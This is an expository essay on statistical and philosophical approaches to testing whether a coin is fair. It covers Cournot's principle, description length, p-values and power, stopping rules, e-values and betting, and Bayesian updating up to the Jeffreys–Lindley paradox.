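A frequentist who won't give probabilities to hypotheses can exclude the made-to-measure machine in another way, by choosing before the coin is flipped which results will count against fairness. For example, a tester might decide to reject fairness if at least 80 of 100 flips are heads. A fair coin has about a 1 in 1.8 billion chance of producing such a result. A hundred heads meet the condition, but the irregular sequence with 53 heads does not. If the tester had instead written down that irregular sequence in advance and the coin had then produced it, that would also be a reason to reject fairness.

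This reasoning rests on Cournot's principle. In its strong form, the principle is that an event of very small probability, singled out beforehand, will not happen on a given trial. The Swiss mathematician Jacob Bernoulli had the idea first and called such events morally impossible. In a book published in 1713, he suggested that magistrates should set how much certainty is enough, perhaps 99/100 or 999/1000. Borel later added stricter limits to his one in a million: 10^−15 on the scale of the Earth and 10^−50 on the scale of the cosmos. The probability of 100 heads in a row is negligible on the scale of the Earth, but a streak must reach 167 heads to be negligible on the scale of the cosmos.

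Cournot's principle connects probability to observation, which the axioms of probability alone do not do. The axioms let us calculate that a fair coin has a probability of 2^−100 of landing heads 100 times in a row, but they don't rule out that happening. Shafer and Vovk think Cournot was the first to claim, in 1843, that the theory gains empirical meaning only by ruling such events out. Cournot compared these events to a heavy cone balancing on its tip, which is mathematically possible but physically impossible. With the principle, a record of flips can contradict the claim that a coin is fair. *Cournot's principle for measure-theoretic probability* (2024) recounts that the French mathematician Paul Lévy considered the principle probability's only connection to reality.

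Some writers accepted only a weak form, that events of very small probability happen very rarely in repeated trials. This isn't enough to estimate a coin's probability of heads, p, from one long series of flips. It implies that the frequency of heads is usually close to p, but we also have to assume that it is close in this series.

The German philosopher Johannes von Kries rejected the principle in 1886, saying that it repeated d'Alembert's mistake, because improbable events can happen. Shafer and Vovk observe that this can look like a dispute about words, since both sides act as if the improbable event won't happen. But von Kries's point matters to anyone who tests coins, because a fair coin could land heads 80 times in 100, and the tester would then wrongly reject it as unfair.

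Taken literally, the principle would also rule out every possible sequence of flips. *Dynamics & Predictions in the Co-Event Interpretation* (2009), a physics paper, raises this problem for complete histories of repeated trials. We avoid it by singling out events beforehand, as long as we single out only a few. If we list m events, each with a probability of at most q, the probability that any of them happens is at most mq. For example, if we list a thousand features with a probability of one in a billion each, a fair coin has a probability of at most one in a million of showing any of them. But if we list all 2^100 sequences of 100 flips, one of them is certain to occur.

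Most people who are struck by a long run of heads haven't announced a test beforehand. Gurevich and Passmore (2011), in *Impugning Randomness, Convincingly*, therefore require only that the description of the event be independent of the result. Someone who hasn't seen the flips can supply such a description afterwards. So can someone who has seen them, if the description is short enough that someone could naturally have written it in advance. "All tosses but the last one came up heads" is short enough, but a list of 41 jumbled results is not.

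A real example is Nicholas Caputo, a Democrat and county clerk in New Jersey, who for decades drew lots for the top line on the ballot. Democrats won it 40 times out of 41. If each draw had been a fair choice between two parties, the probability of Democrats winning at least 40 would have been about 1 in 50 billion. Nobody had specified this result in advance, but a large excess of Democratic wins is the obvious thing to look for when a Democrat runs the draw. In 1985 the state's Supreme Court suggested changes to the procedure, and Caputo was not punished.

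### Short descriptions

Laplace also explained why 100 heads seem extraordinary. Regular sequences are few, and irregular ones are "incomparably more numerous". In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently made this precise. We can write heads as 1 and tails as 0, and choose a programming language in which programs are also strings of 0s and 1s. The description length of a sequence, or its Kolmogorov complexity, is the number of digits (bits) in the shortest program that prints the sequence and stops. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Hutter, 2007) gives the example of a 64-digit string that we can describe as "32 repetitions of '01'". For most strings, we can do no better than write out the digits.

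We can prove this by counting. Consider all sequences of n flips, and ask how many have a description more than c bits shorter than n. Such a description has at most n − c − 1 bits, and the number of strings that short is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n − c − 1) = 2^(n − c) − 1.

Each program prints at most one sequence, so fewer than 2^(n − c) of the 2^n sequences, or fewer than 1 in 2^c, have a description shorter than n − c bits. For 100 flips and c = 20, fewer than one sequence in a million has a description shorter than 80 bits.

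Having a description shorter than 80 bits is therefore a feature that we can choose in advance and that is rare if the coin is fair. It covers many patterns at once, including ones nobody has thought of yet. Shen suggests a practical version, which is flipping a coin a million times and compressing the results with an ordinary program such as gzip. He writes that however often people repeat this, they will never shorten the results by more than 1%, because fewer than 1 in 2^10,000 sequences can be compressed that much.

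Description length also helps compare rival explanations. Vitányi compares the probability that fair flips produce a sequence, 2^−n, with the probability that fair flips produce a program of l bits that prints it, which is at least 2^−l. If a 40-bit program prints 100 heads, the second explanation is 2^60 times as probable as the first. A program that prints an irregular sequence has to contain the sequence, so it is about 100 bits long and has no advantage. This comparison reproduces the tiny starting credence of the made-to-measure machine, but only if short programs are a good model of real causes. A two-headed coin deserves some prior credence because people manufacture such coins, whatever the length of the program.

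The definition depends on the language. Switching between two general-purpose languages changes description lengths by at most a fixed number of bits. That number is negligible for a billion flips, but it could exceed 100, which matters for a short sequence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains how to rig a language in favour of any one string. We let the program "1" print that string, and put a 0 in front of every other program. If we pick the irregular sequence, it gets a one-bit description, and all other descriptions are only one bit longer. So we have to choose the language before we see the flips, just as we have to choose the feature in a test.

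No program can calculate description lengths in general. If one could, we could add a few lines to make it search through all strings in order and print the first with no description shorter than a million bits. The new program would itself be a description of that string, and far shorter than a million bits, since the number 1,000,000 takes only 20 bits to write. So although we can prove that a sequence has a short description by finding one, failing to find one proves little. If some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, as cryptographers generally assume, then a short program can turn 1,000 bits into ten billion that no fast test can distinguish from coin flips.

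The method also doesn't work for a handful of flips. Any program that prints HHHHH is likely to be longer than five bits, so it's no shorter than one that prints HTHHT. Eagle concludes in *Probability and Randomness* that, judged by their results alone, either all short sequences are random or none are. Five heads may still be good evidence against fairness if the coin came from a magician.

General-purpose programming languages also leave out what people know about a situation. Gurevich and Passmore imagine a lottery with ten million tickets, won by the wife of the man who runs it. Her name needn't have a shorter description than a stranger's, but "a close relative of the organiser" is a short description to anyone who suspects fraud. Shen makes a similar point about a coin that exactly repeats an earlier irregular sequence. To deal with such cases, one can measure the length of the shortest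 description available to someone who already has the relevant information, such as a record of the earlier flips.

### Half heads, but not independent

If a coin lands HTHTHT… for 100 flips, like the output of the alternating machine, a test that counts heads will not detect a problem, because exactly half the flips are heads. A biased coin doesn't explain the sequence better than a fair one either. If the flips are independent and each has probability p of heads, the sequence has probability p^50(1 − p)^50, which is largest at p = 1/2. The alternating pattern is evidence that the flips are not independent.

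To test independence, we can count switches, the places where a flip differs from the one before. With a fair coin, each of the 99 neighbouring pairs is a switch with probability 1/2, independently of the others, so the number of switches has the same distribution as the number of heads in 99 flips, with a mean of 49.5 and a standard deviation of about 5. The alternating sequence has 99 switches, about ten standard deviations too many. Less regular sequences can also fail, since a fair coin produces 70 or more switches in only about one in 43,000 series of 100 flips.

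An alternating sequence also counts against fairness when we compare fairness with rival hypotheses. Suppose that the first flip is equally likely to be heads or tails, and that each later flip differs from the one before with probability 0.9. An alternating sequence of 100 flips then has a probability of 0.5 × 0.9^99, or about 0.000015. This is tiny, but it's about 2 × 10^25 times the probability that a fair coin gives the same sequence.

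Counting heads and switches still misses some patterns. One of Vitányi's examples, with 1 as heads, is

THTTTHHTHHTTTTTHTHTTHHHTTH.

The sequence THTTTHHTHHTTTTTHTHTTHHHTTH has 11 heads in 26 flips, and 13 of its 25 adjacent pairs switch between heads and tails. Both counts are unremarkable for a fair coin. But with tails written as 0 and heads as 1, the sequence is the start of a list of all binary strings, shortest first: 0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11, 000, 001 and so on. Someone who noticed this after the flips would have good reason to doubt that they were fair, and could check by predicting the next few.

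### How far the answers agree

100 heads and HTHTHT… count against the standard model, and a typical irregular sequence does not, whether we compare the model with rivals, choose a feature in advance or look for short descriptions. Betting shows why these methods so often agree. Shafer proposes that we test a hypothesis by betting against it instead of waiting for an event of small probability. Suppose you have one dollar to bet against fairness, at fair odds, before 100 flips. If you bet it all on heads every time and 100 heads come up, you will have 2^100 dollars. If you spread it evenly over all the sequences, you will get your dollar back whatever happens. If you put ten cents on all heads and ten cents on strict alternation, you will have about 2^100/10 dollars if either sequence comes up.

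A Bayesian can read the division of the dollar as prior credences in the rival hypotheses, and a frequentist can read it as a choice of features to test. Either way, there is only one dollar, and nobody can move it to the winning sequence after the flips. A programming language imposes a similar limit because it has few short programs, so only a few sequences can have one.

By comparing rival explanations, we learn which one the flips favour, but only among those we have thought of. A test lets us reject fairness without knowing what is wrong with the coin. We usually can't be sure how long a sequence's shortest description is, so Eagle recommends asking directly how likely it is that a chance process produced the results. He regards a recognisable pattern as substantial but not conclusive evidence against chance.

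A feature that is rare under fairness can be a bad test of it. Exactly 500,000 heads in a million flips is improbable for a fair coin, but even less probable for any biased coin with independent flips. A tester who chose this result in advance as grounds for rejecting fairness would be rejecting p = 1/2 on evidence that favours it over every other value of p. The result could still be evidence for some mechanism that keeps heads and tails balanced. To choose a sensible test, we therefore need some idea of how the coin might be unfair.

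## Testing fairness with error rates

Suppose a coin lands heads 60 times in 100 flips. A frequentist tester chooses a rule for judging coins and works out how often that rule would lead to mistakes. The tester doesn't assign a probability to this coin being fair, because whether it is fair is a fixed fact, and Neyman gave no probability to fixed facts.

### Sixty heads in a hundred flips

A fair coin lands heads exactly 60 times in 100 with probability 0.011. That figure alone is a poor measure of surprise, because even the most probable count, 50, has a probability of only 0.080. The statistician Ronald Fisher's significance test therefore adds up the probabilities of all the results that are at least as extreme. Writing C(100, k) for the number of orders in which 100 flips can give k heads, the probability of 60 or more heads is

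[C(100, 60) + C(100, 61) + … + C(100, 100)] / 2^100 = 0.0284.

A tester with no prior suspicion about the direction of any bias would find 40 heads or fewer just as surprising, and those results have the same total probability. Adding the two probabilities gives the two-sided p-value, 0.057.

Phenomenal World's *Who cares about stopping rules?* (2018) stresses that this number depends on human decisions. The tester chose to count heads rather than, say, switches between heads and tails, and chose to test for bias in both directions. A tester who suspected a bias towards heads before the flips could report 0.028, but not one who chose that direction after seeing them. That tester would have chosen tails if tails had led, and so would reject fair coins twice as often as the reported figure implies.

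By convention, many testers reject a hypothesis if the p-value is 0.05 or less. They would reject fairness after 61 heads, which has a p-value of 0.035, but not after 60, which has a p-value just above 0.05. The evidence is almost the same in both cases, but any fixed cutoff separates some results that are nearly alike.

The p-value of 0.057 is the probability that a fair coin would give a result at least this far from an even split, not the probability that the coin is fair. The two can be very different. Suppose a box contains 900 fair coins and 100 that land heads with probability 0.6. If someone flips each coin 100 times and rejects fairness at the 5% level, they will reject about 32 of the fair coins and 46 of the biased ones. About 41% of the rejected coins are then fair, although the rule rejects a fair coin less than 5% of the time. With fewer biased coins in the box, that percentage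 would be higher.

### The values the flips don't reject

The tester can ask the same question about every other value of p. The probability of 60 or more heads is 2.5% if p is 0.497, and smaller if p is lower. The probability of 60 or fewer heads is 2.5% if p is 0.697, and smaller if p is higher. The values in between, from about 0.50 to 0.70, form the exact 95% confidence interval for p. The interval barely includes 1/2, which is consistent with a p-value slightly above 0.05.

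The 95% describes the method. If many people each flip a coin 100 times and calculate an interval this way, their intervals will differ, but in the long run at least 95% of them will contain the p of the coin flipped, whatever its value. For a fair coin the figure is 96.5%, because the interval excludes 1/2 only when there are 39 or fewer heads or 61 or more. The figure is above 95% because the number of heads must be a whole number, so the method usually can't reach exactly 95%.

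Once the tester has calculated the interval from 0.497 to 0.697, its endpoints are fixed. Neyman would have said that it either contains p or doesn't, just as the coin under the hand is either heads or tails. The method also doesn't require anyone to be 95% sure that the interval contains p. Someone who gets 61 heads with a coin from their change will have an interval that excludes 1/2, but may still sensibly think the coin is close to fair, because they know a lot about coins that the calculation leaves out.

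### Two kinds of error

In the 1930s Neyman and Egon Pearson turned testing into a choice between two actions, either of which can be a mistake. The tester can reject a fair coin or fail to reject a biased one. Testing at the 5% level limits the probability of the first error to 5%. The power of a test is the probability that it rejects when p has some particular value other than 1/2, so high power means a low probability of the second error at that value.

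The test with 100 flips rejects fairness after 61 or more heads or 39 or fewer. If p is 0.6, this happens 46% of the time, so the test misses the bias more than half the time. If p is 0.508, the test rejects fairness about 3.8% of the time, compared with 3.5% for a fair coin, so it is useless for detecting a bias that small.

To find how many flips would be enough, recall that the proportion of heads typically differs from p by about 1/(2√n). A 5% test rejects when the proportion is more than 1.96 of these standard deviations from 1/2. For the proportion to end up beyond that line 80% of the time, p itself has to be a further 0.84 standard deviations out, or 2.80 in all. For p = 0.508 we need

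0.008 = 2.80 / (2√n),

which gives √n ≈ 175 and n ≈ 31,000. Halving the bias multiplies the number of flips by four.

| Probability of heads | Flips needed for 80% power at the 5% level |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | about 200 |
| 0.55 | about 800 |
| 0.51 | about 20,000 |
| 0.508 | about 31,000 |
| 0.501 | about 2 million |

Failing to reject fairness therefore doesn't establish it. With 60 heads, the test doesn't reject p = 1/2, but it doesn't reject p = 0.69 either, and both can't be true. Neyman came to prefer "no evidence against H is found", where H is the hypothesis, to "do not reject H", as Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026) note in *E-values as statistical evidence*.

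A confidence interval is more informative here. If a coin landed heads on half of 31,000 flips, the interval would run from about 0.494 to 0.506, which excludes 0.508 but not 0.504. More flips would narrow the interval, but no finite number would narrow it to 1/2 alone. The largest coin-flipping experiment used 350,757 flips. A test with hundreds of millions of flips would probably reject the hypothesis that a coin with p = 0.5001 is fair, even though such a coin is fair enough for any practical purpose.

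### Nine heads and three tails

All these calculations assumed that the tester had fixed the number of flips beforehand. In *Inference for a Bernoulli process (a Bayesian view)*, Lindley and Phillips (1976) gave an example in which the result of the test depends on whether the tester did so. A coin lands heads nine times and tails three times, and the last flip is a tail. The tester wants to know whether the coin favours heads.

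If the plan was to flip 12 times, the results at least as extreme are nine, ten, eleven and twelve heads. They account for 220 + 66 + 12 + 1 = 299 of the 4,096 possible sequences, so the one-sided p-value is 0.073. If the plan was to stop at the third tail, the results at least as extreme are those in which the third tail comes on the 12th flip or later. This happens when the first 11 flips contain at most two tails, as they do in 1 + 11 + 55 = 67 of 2,048 possible sequences, so the p-value is 0.033. A test at the 5% level therefore rejects fairness under the second plan but not the first, even though the 12 flips are the same.

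| Plan | One-sided p-value | Likelihood of p |
|---|---|---|
| Flip 12 times | 0.073 | 220 p^9(1 − p)^3 |
| Stop at the third tail | 0.033 | 55 p^9(1 − p)^3 |

The two likelihoods differ only by a factor of four, whatever the value of p. Under either plan, the data are 4.8 times as probable if p is 3/4 as if p is 1/2. According to the likelihood principle, results with proportional likelihoods carry the same evidence about p, so the plan shouldn't matter. Bayesians who choose their prior without regard to the plan obey the principle, since a constant factor cancels out of Bayes' theorem.

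In 1962 the statistician Allan Birnbaum derived the principle from two others that many frequentists find harmless. Under the sufficiency principle, two results carry the same evidence about p if they share a summary that keeps all the information about p in the data, given the model. Under the conditionality principle, if someone flips a second coin to choose between two experiments, only the experiment they perform matters. Suppose the second coin chooses between the two plans above. The likelihoods are proportional, so a summary that omits the plan loses no information about p. By sufficiency, nine heads and three tails are then the same evidence whichever plan the coin chose. By conditionality, each plan's result carries the same evidence as it would have if nobody had flipped the second coin. So nine heads and three tails are the same evidence under either plan, even without the second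 coin.

Mayo, who defends significance tests, is among those who reject this proof. In outline, they object that a frequentist who omits the plan has to average the two error rates, which gives 0.053, but the conditionality principle forbids averaging over an experiment that nobody performed. Birnbaum himself later gave up the likelihood principle because it conflicted with limiting the probability of seriously misleading conclusions.

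Frequentists reply that the figures 0.073 and 0.033 describe two procedures with different error rates. A tester who always flips 12 times and rejects if nine or more land heads will reject 7.3% of fair coins. One who always stops at the third tail and rejects if it takes at least 12 flips will reject 3.3%. The philosophers Colin Howson and Peter Urbach, whom Phenomenal World quotes, call this dependence on the plan "a decisive objection to the whole approach". Mayo thinks a test should take the plan into account.

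The reply is sound, but it requires the tester to have a plan for more than the flips that took place. Chugg and colleagues describe researchers who test a treatment on 50 patients and tell their boss only that the result is promising. The boss agrees to pay for 30 more, then learns that the p-value is 0.1 and cancels. The researchers have the 50 patients they planned, but their p-value is no longer valid, because with different results the trial would have gone on to 80. A valid p-value therefore depends on what people would have done in situations that never arose, which often nobody knows.

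*The Foundations of Statistical Inference*, the record of a 1959 meeting in London, shows statisticians changing their views on whether the stopping rule matters. George Barnard had argued in 1947 that it was irrelevant. When Leonard Savage heard the idea from Barnard in 1952, he thought it a scandal that a professional could advance something so plainly wrong, but by 1959 he could scarcely believe that anyone resisted it. By then Barnard thought the rule irrelevant only to a choice among stated hypotheses, such as p = 1/2 and p = 3/4, and not to a test of one hypothesis with no stated rival. He said that if somebody sets out to demonstrate extrasensory perception and vows to continue until the result is significant at one in ten thousand, we should look at how long it took them.

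### Testing after every flip

Peter Armitage, who worked on medical trials, put the worry more sharply at the same meeting. He said that if a man deliberately stops collecting data once they have strayed far enough from his hypothesis, "Thou shalt be misled if thou dost not know that".

Suppose a tester sets a fixed significance level of 0.05, calculates the two-sided p-value after every flip, and stops as soon as it is 0.05 or less. If there is no limit on the number of flips, the tester will eventually reject a fair coin with probability 1. The first possible rejection comes after six flips, since six matching results have a p-value of 1/32. Even someone who tests only ten times, after every 100 flips up to 1,000, will reject a fair coin more than 15% of the time.

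If there is no limit on the flips, the tester will reject a fair coin with probability 1, though the wait may be extremely long. Suppose that there has been no rejection after n flips, where n is large, and the tester continues until the total is 100n. The new flips outnumber the old by 99 to 1, so the old ones can do little to keep the number of heads near half the total, and the probability of a rejection at flip 100n is at least 4%. If the coin isn't rejected then, the tester can continue until the total has grown a hundredfold again. The probability of no rejection after k such stretches is at most 0.96^k, which shrinks to zero as k grows.

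The laws of large numbers don't prevent this. The proportion of heads approaches 1/2, but the margin that the 5% test allows also shrinks, at the rate 1/√n, and the proportion repeatedly falls outside it.

Savage replied to Armitage that nobody can be sure of misleading a Bayesian in this way. His example used an urn, but a coin works equally well. Suppose p is either 3/4 or 1/4. Each head triples the ratio of the data's probability under p = 3/4 to its probability under p = 1/4, and each tail divides that ratio by three. To push the ratio above 10, someone must keep flipping until heads outnumber tails by three. If p is 1/4, the probability that heads ever lead by one is 1/3, so the probability that they ever lead by three is 1/27, even with no limit on the number of flips.

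David Cox objected that this protection comes from answering a different question. A Bayesian who spreads belief over many values of p assigns very little probability to values close to 1/2, and so nearly rules out a tiny bias before the first flip. Savage conceded that simple priors often misrepresent what people think, but saw no reason to switch to a method that fits no prior.

### Betting against fairness

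Savage's bound applies to any two fully stated hypotheses, and a frequentist can use it too. Ville had already proved a more general version in 1939, which gives an error rate for Shafer's tests by betting.

The tester starts with 1 unit of money and bets against the coin's fairness at fair odds, without borrowing. A tester who stakes a fifth of their money on heads each time multiplies it by 1.2 after a head and by 0.8 after a tail. Those factors are 0.6/0.5 and 0.4/0.5, so this tester's wealth is always the likelihood of p = 0.6 divided by the likelihood of p = 1/2. The tester rejects fairness if their wealth ever reaches 20 units.

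If the coin is fair, the probability that the tester's wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. To prove this, suppose the tester stops betting once the wealth reaches 20. Each bet is fair, so the tester's average wealth after N flips is still 1. If q is the probability of having reached 20 by then, those cases contribute at least 20q to the average, and the others can't contribute less than zero. So 20q is at most 1, and q is at most 1/20. This is true for every N, so the bound also holds for a game without end. Vovk and Shen state this result, known as Ville's inequality, in *Prequential Randomness*.

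The guarantee therefore holds under any stopping plan, or none. A tester who stakes half their money on heads every time will have 1.5^9 × 0.5^3 = 4.8 times their starting money after nine heads and three tails, whether they meant to flip 12 times, stop at the third tail, or stop when they got bored. This number is the likelihood ratio used under the likelihood principle, and it comes with an error rate that frequentists can accept.

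Statisticians now call such quantities e-values. An e-value is a nonnegative number whose average is at most 1 if the tested hypothesis is true. Interest in e-values has grown quickly since about 2020. Chugg and colleagues compared them with p-values, likelihood ratios and Bayes factors on 21 properties that various schools of statistics want from a measure of evidence. One advantage over p-values is that later experimenters can continue the game. Suppose one laboratory ends with 7 units, and a second, encouraged by that result, flips the coin again and ends with 3. Their results multiply to 21, which is enough to reject the hypothesis that the coin is fair. The usual ways of combining p-values fail when the first result influences the decision to run the second experiment.

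Shen's compression test also amounts to a bet. If a program such as zip shortens a series of flips by b bits, then 2^b is an e-value against fairness, so saving five bits turns a stake of 1 into 32. Boris Ryabko and Viktor Monarev used this test in 2005 to show that the output of standard random number generators was not so random. The test gives evidence against fairness without requiring a believable alternative, since nobody thinks zip describes how the numbers arose.

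#### The cost of stopping at will

The tester's winnings depend on how they bet. After 60 heads and 40 tails, a tester who staked a fifth of their current money on heads at each flip has 7.5 units, the most any fixed fraction could have earned. One who divided the initial unit between that strategy and its mirror image on tails has about 3.7. One who staked three fifths on heads each time has 0.0002, even though most of the flips were heads. A small e-value is therefore not evidence of fairness by itself, because it may only show that the bets were bad, and a tester who never bets has exactly 1 whatever the flips are.

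The freedom to stop at any time also reduces power. Suppose p is 0.508 and a tester has correctly guessed the size of the bias but doesn't know its direction, so they stake half their starting money on a bias toward heads and half on a bias toward tails. By my calculation from the standard model, their wealth reaches 20 within 31,000 flips about two times in three, while the ordinary test detects the bias four times in five.

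 The betting tester can often stop sooner, though, and can carry on past 31,000 flips if the matter is still open.

Part of the loss comes from the threshold. The proof allowed for testers who land exactly on 20 or lose everything, but real testers often jump past 20, and those who fall short usually have some money left. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) uses these gaps to justify thresholds below 20. A tester who commits to a maximum number of flips can use a lower threshold and still stop early, but may lose the 5% guarantee by flipping beyond the maximum. *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (2026) also assumes a maximum, but replaces the betting strategy with a running prediction of the ordinary test's final result. Someone who knows how many flips they can make therefore has better options than waiting for 20 units. Betting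 is most useful to people who don't know how many they can make, or whose readers have no reason to trust what they say they planned.

### What a tester means by p = 1/2

Every error rate in these tests is calculated on the assumption that p is 1/2. A tester who accepts Hájek's objections can't take this to mean that half the flips land heads, or that half would in an endless series. The tester could instead interpret p as a chance. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, offers another interpretation, which needs neither chances nor degrees of belief.

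On this account, every probability is the output of a prediction method, which reduces a situation to a few features and turns them into a number. Someone predicting the roll of a die ignores the croupier's name and the surface of the table, and calculates from the symmetry of the die. Calling the die "fair" is part of this simplified description. Another method may keep more features and give different numbers, as when Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device in the 1960s that predicted roulette better than the usual odds. Höltgen concludes that there are no true probabilities to discover, even in a casino.

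Prediction methods can still be better or worse. Höltgen calls predictions calibrated on a set of events if they add up to the number of those events that occur. A method that gives heads a probability of 1/2 on each of 100 flips predicts 50 heads, so if 60 land heads, it is off by ten. Calibration also depends on which set of events is chosen. For the machine that alternates between heads and tails, constant predictions of 1/2 are calibrated over any even number of consecutive flips, but badly miscalibrated on the flips that follow a head, which all land tails.

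On this view, testing whether p is 1/2 means asking whether predictions of 1/2 would be calibrated on some larger set of flips that we care about. Höltgen supports the step from a sample to the larger set by counting possible samples. If a method's average error over the whole set is 0.2, fewer than 0.4% of the possible samples of 500 have an average error below 0.05. We can read the p-value for 60 heads in 100 flips the same way. If exactly half of a million flips are heads, about 5.7% of the possible selections of 100 flips contain at least 60 heads or at most 40. We get this percentage by counting combinations, so it involves no prior notion of probability.

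The 100 flips we saw may still be an atypical selection. Höltgen accepts that we need some reason to think the sample unbiased, and doesn't claim to solve the problem of induction. A frequentist who relies on Cournot's principle makes a similar leap by inferring that an outcome didn't happen here because it is rare among the possibilities.

Betting tests suit this account well because they can test predictions directly. In the game that Vovk and Shen study, a forecaster announces a probability before each result, and a gambler bets at the odds it implies. The game doesn't assume that a probability law produces the results. If the gambler grows rich without ever risking debt, the forecasts were bad, whatever the coin is like. The standard model is needed only for the claim that a fair coin would allow this at most one time in 20.

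Höltgen's view is close to Neyman's, and both rely on experience to show where the calculations apply, but Höltgen's has trouble explaining what makes a rejection mistaken. If the flips belong to a larger set, rejecting fairness is a mistake when predictions of 1/2 would have done well on that set. But if the coin is lost after 100 flips, 60 of them heads, there is no larger set. Höltgen can say that predictions of 1/2 missed the number of heads by ten and that the method behind them works well for other coins. Someone who believes in chance will say this leaves open whether this coin was fair and the record misleading.

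## Updating beliefs about a coin's bias

A frequentist who sees 60 heads in 100 flips can say how often a test would give the wrong answer, but not how probable it is that this coin is fair. A Bayesian can calculate that probability by starting with credences about p, the coin's probability of heads, and revising them after observing the flips. De Finetti's followers treat p as a device for calculating, but they can use the same arithmetic as people who believe in objective chances.

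### From prior to posterior

Statisticians call the credences before the flips the prior and the credences afterwards the posterior. Because p can have any value from 0 to 1, the prior is usually a curve, and the credence that p lies in some range is the area under that part of the curve. For coins, the handiest curves are the beta distributions. The height of Beta(a, b) at p is proportional to

p^(a − 1)(1 − p)^(b − 1),

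and its mean, a/(a + b), is the credence in heads on the next flip. Beta(1, 1) is a flat line, which spreads credence evenly over all values of p.

To update on k heads in n flips, we multiply the prior's height at each p by the likelihood, p^k(1 − p)^(n − k), and rescale the curve so that its total area is 1. For a Beta(a, b) prior, this adds k to the exponent of p and n − k to the exponent of 1 − p, so the result is Beta(a + k, b + n − k). *The Bayesian Way* (Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes, 2025) uses the standard term "conjugate" for a family of priors that always contains the updated distribution.

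With the uniform prior, 60 heads and 40 tails give a Beta(61, 41) posterior with a mean of 61/102, or 0.598. About 95% of the posterior lies between 0.50 and 0.69, almost the same range as the confidence interval for these flips. The Bayesian can say that p has a 95% probability of lying in this range, which Neyman would not say, and can also report a credence of 2.3% that the coin favours tails.

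These figures depend on the prior. Someone who has handled many coins might start with Beta(500, 500), which puts about 95% of its weight between 0.47 and 0.53. Someone who has heard that the coin is heavily biased might start with Beta(90, 10).

| Prior | Credence in heads at the start | After 60 heads in 100 flips | After 6,000 heads in 10,000 flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.598 | 0.600 |
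| Beta(500, 500) | 0.5 | 0.509 | 0.591 |
| Beta(90, 10) | 0.9 | 0.750 | 0.603 |

### Can a coin be exactly fair?

The uniform prior gives a credence of 0.02 that p is between 0.49 and 0.51, and 0.0002 that it is between 0.4999 and 0.5001. The credence that p is exactly 1/2 is zero, as it is for every beta prior. No number of flips can change this, because Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior credence by a factor, and zero times any factor is zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* likewise says that a surprising success raises our credence in a scientific theory unless that credence started at zero.

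One can instead ask whether the coin is nearly fair, meaning, for example, that p is between 0.49 and 0.51. A uniform prior assigns this range a credence of 2%. Getting 60 heads in 100 flips hardly changes that credence, but getting 5,000 heads in 10,000 flips raises it to about 95%. Near fairness is enough for a gambler, who loses little by treating 0.501 as 1/2. However, someone has to choose the range that counts as nearly fair.

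The other way is to assign some of the prior probability to exactly p = 1/2 and spread the rest over other values. The need for such a lump of probability first arose with general laws. Under the uniform prior, after k heads in n flips, the probability that the next flip is heads is (k + 1)/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) recounts that Laplace applied the rule to the sunrise, counting 1,826,213 sunrises in 5,000 years. The rule makes tomorrow's sunrise almost certain, but it gives only about an even chance that the sun will rise every day for the next 5,000 years, and zero probability that it will always rise.

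Evidence can therefore support a law only if we start with some credence in it. *J. B. S. Haldane’s Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* (Etz and Wagenmakers, 2015) traces this step to three articles that Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys published between 1919 and 1923. "This coin is exactly fair" is a precise claim of the same kind.

### Ten heads in a row

If the prior gives positive probability to the coin being exactly fair, a Bayesian can compare fairness with bias using the Bayes factor, which is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under the other. Multiplying the prior odds by the Bayes factor gives the posterior odds.

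If "biased" means that the coin's probability of heads is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, then every possible number of heads is equally probable. Ten flips can give eleven different numbers of heads, so a biased coin lands heads all ten times with probability 1/11, compared with 1/1,024 for a fair coin. Ten heads in a row therefore favour bias by 1,024/11, or about 93 to 1. In 100 flips, a biased coin lands heads exactly 60 times with probability 1/101, or 0.0099, compared with 0.0108 for a fair coin. Sixty heads therefore barely change the odds, favouring fairness by only 1.1 to 1.

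This may seem odd, since 60 heads is nearly enough to reject fairness at the 5% level. A different alternative could make the evidence against fairness look stronger, but Lopes and Polson (2018) point out in *Bayesian Hypothesis Testing* that none can do better than one that puts all its weight on p = 0.6, the observed proportion. The data favor that alternative over fairness by about 7.5 to 1, so someone who starts with even odds must still have a credence of at least 0.118 in fairness, about twice the p-value of 0.057.

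A two-headed coin is a more definite rival. Suppose we start with a credence of 1 in 1,000 that a coin has two heads, and otherwise take it to be fair. After ten heads, our credence that it has two heads is

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999/1,024) = 0.506,

or about 51%. After twenty heads it is 99.9%.

Ten heads also favour the two-headed coin over the uniform spread, by 11 to 1. J. B. S. Haldane published the general result in 1932 that n successes in a row favour the hypothesis that every trial succeeds over a uniform spread by n + 1 to 1. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) describes his reasoning. We can also compare all three hypotheses at once. If we start by giving 0.1% to the two-headed coin, 0.1% to the uniform spread and the rest to fairness, our credences after ten heads are 48%, 4% and 47%, respectively. If the next flip is a tail, our credence in fairness rises to 98.5%.

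### The Jeffreys–Lindley paradox

Suppose a coin lands heads 501,000 times in a million flips. That is two standard deviations above half, so the p-value is about 0.046 and a test at the 5% level rejects fairness. A fair coin gives exactly 501,000 heads with a probability of 0.000108. If the coin is instead biased, with every bias considered equally likely, the probability is about one in a million. So although the test rejects fairness, the result is about 108 times as probable if the coin is fair, and someone who began with even odds between these two hypotheses should now be about 99% sure that it is.

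Dennis Lindley made this conflict famous in 1957. But Wagenmakers and Ly (2021), in *History and Nature of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox*, show that Jeffreys had been explaining it since 1935 and had built his tests around it. For a coin with z standard deviations more heads than half in n flips, the Bayes factor in favour of fairness, against the uniform alternative, is roughly

√(2n/π) × e^(−z²/2).

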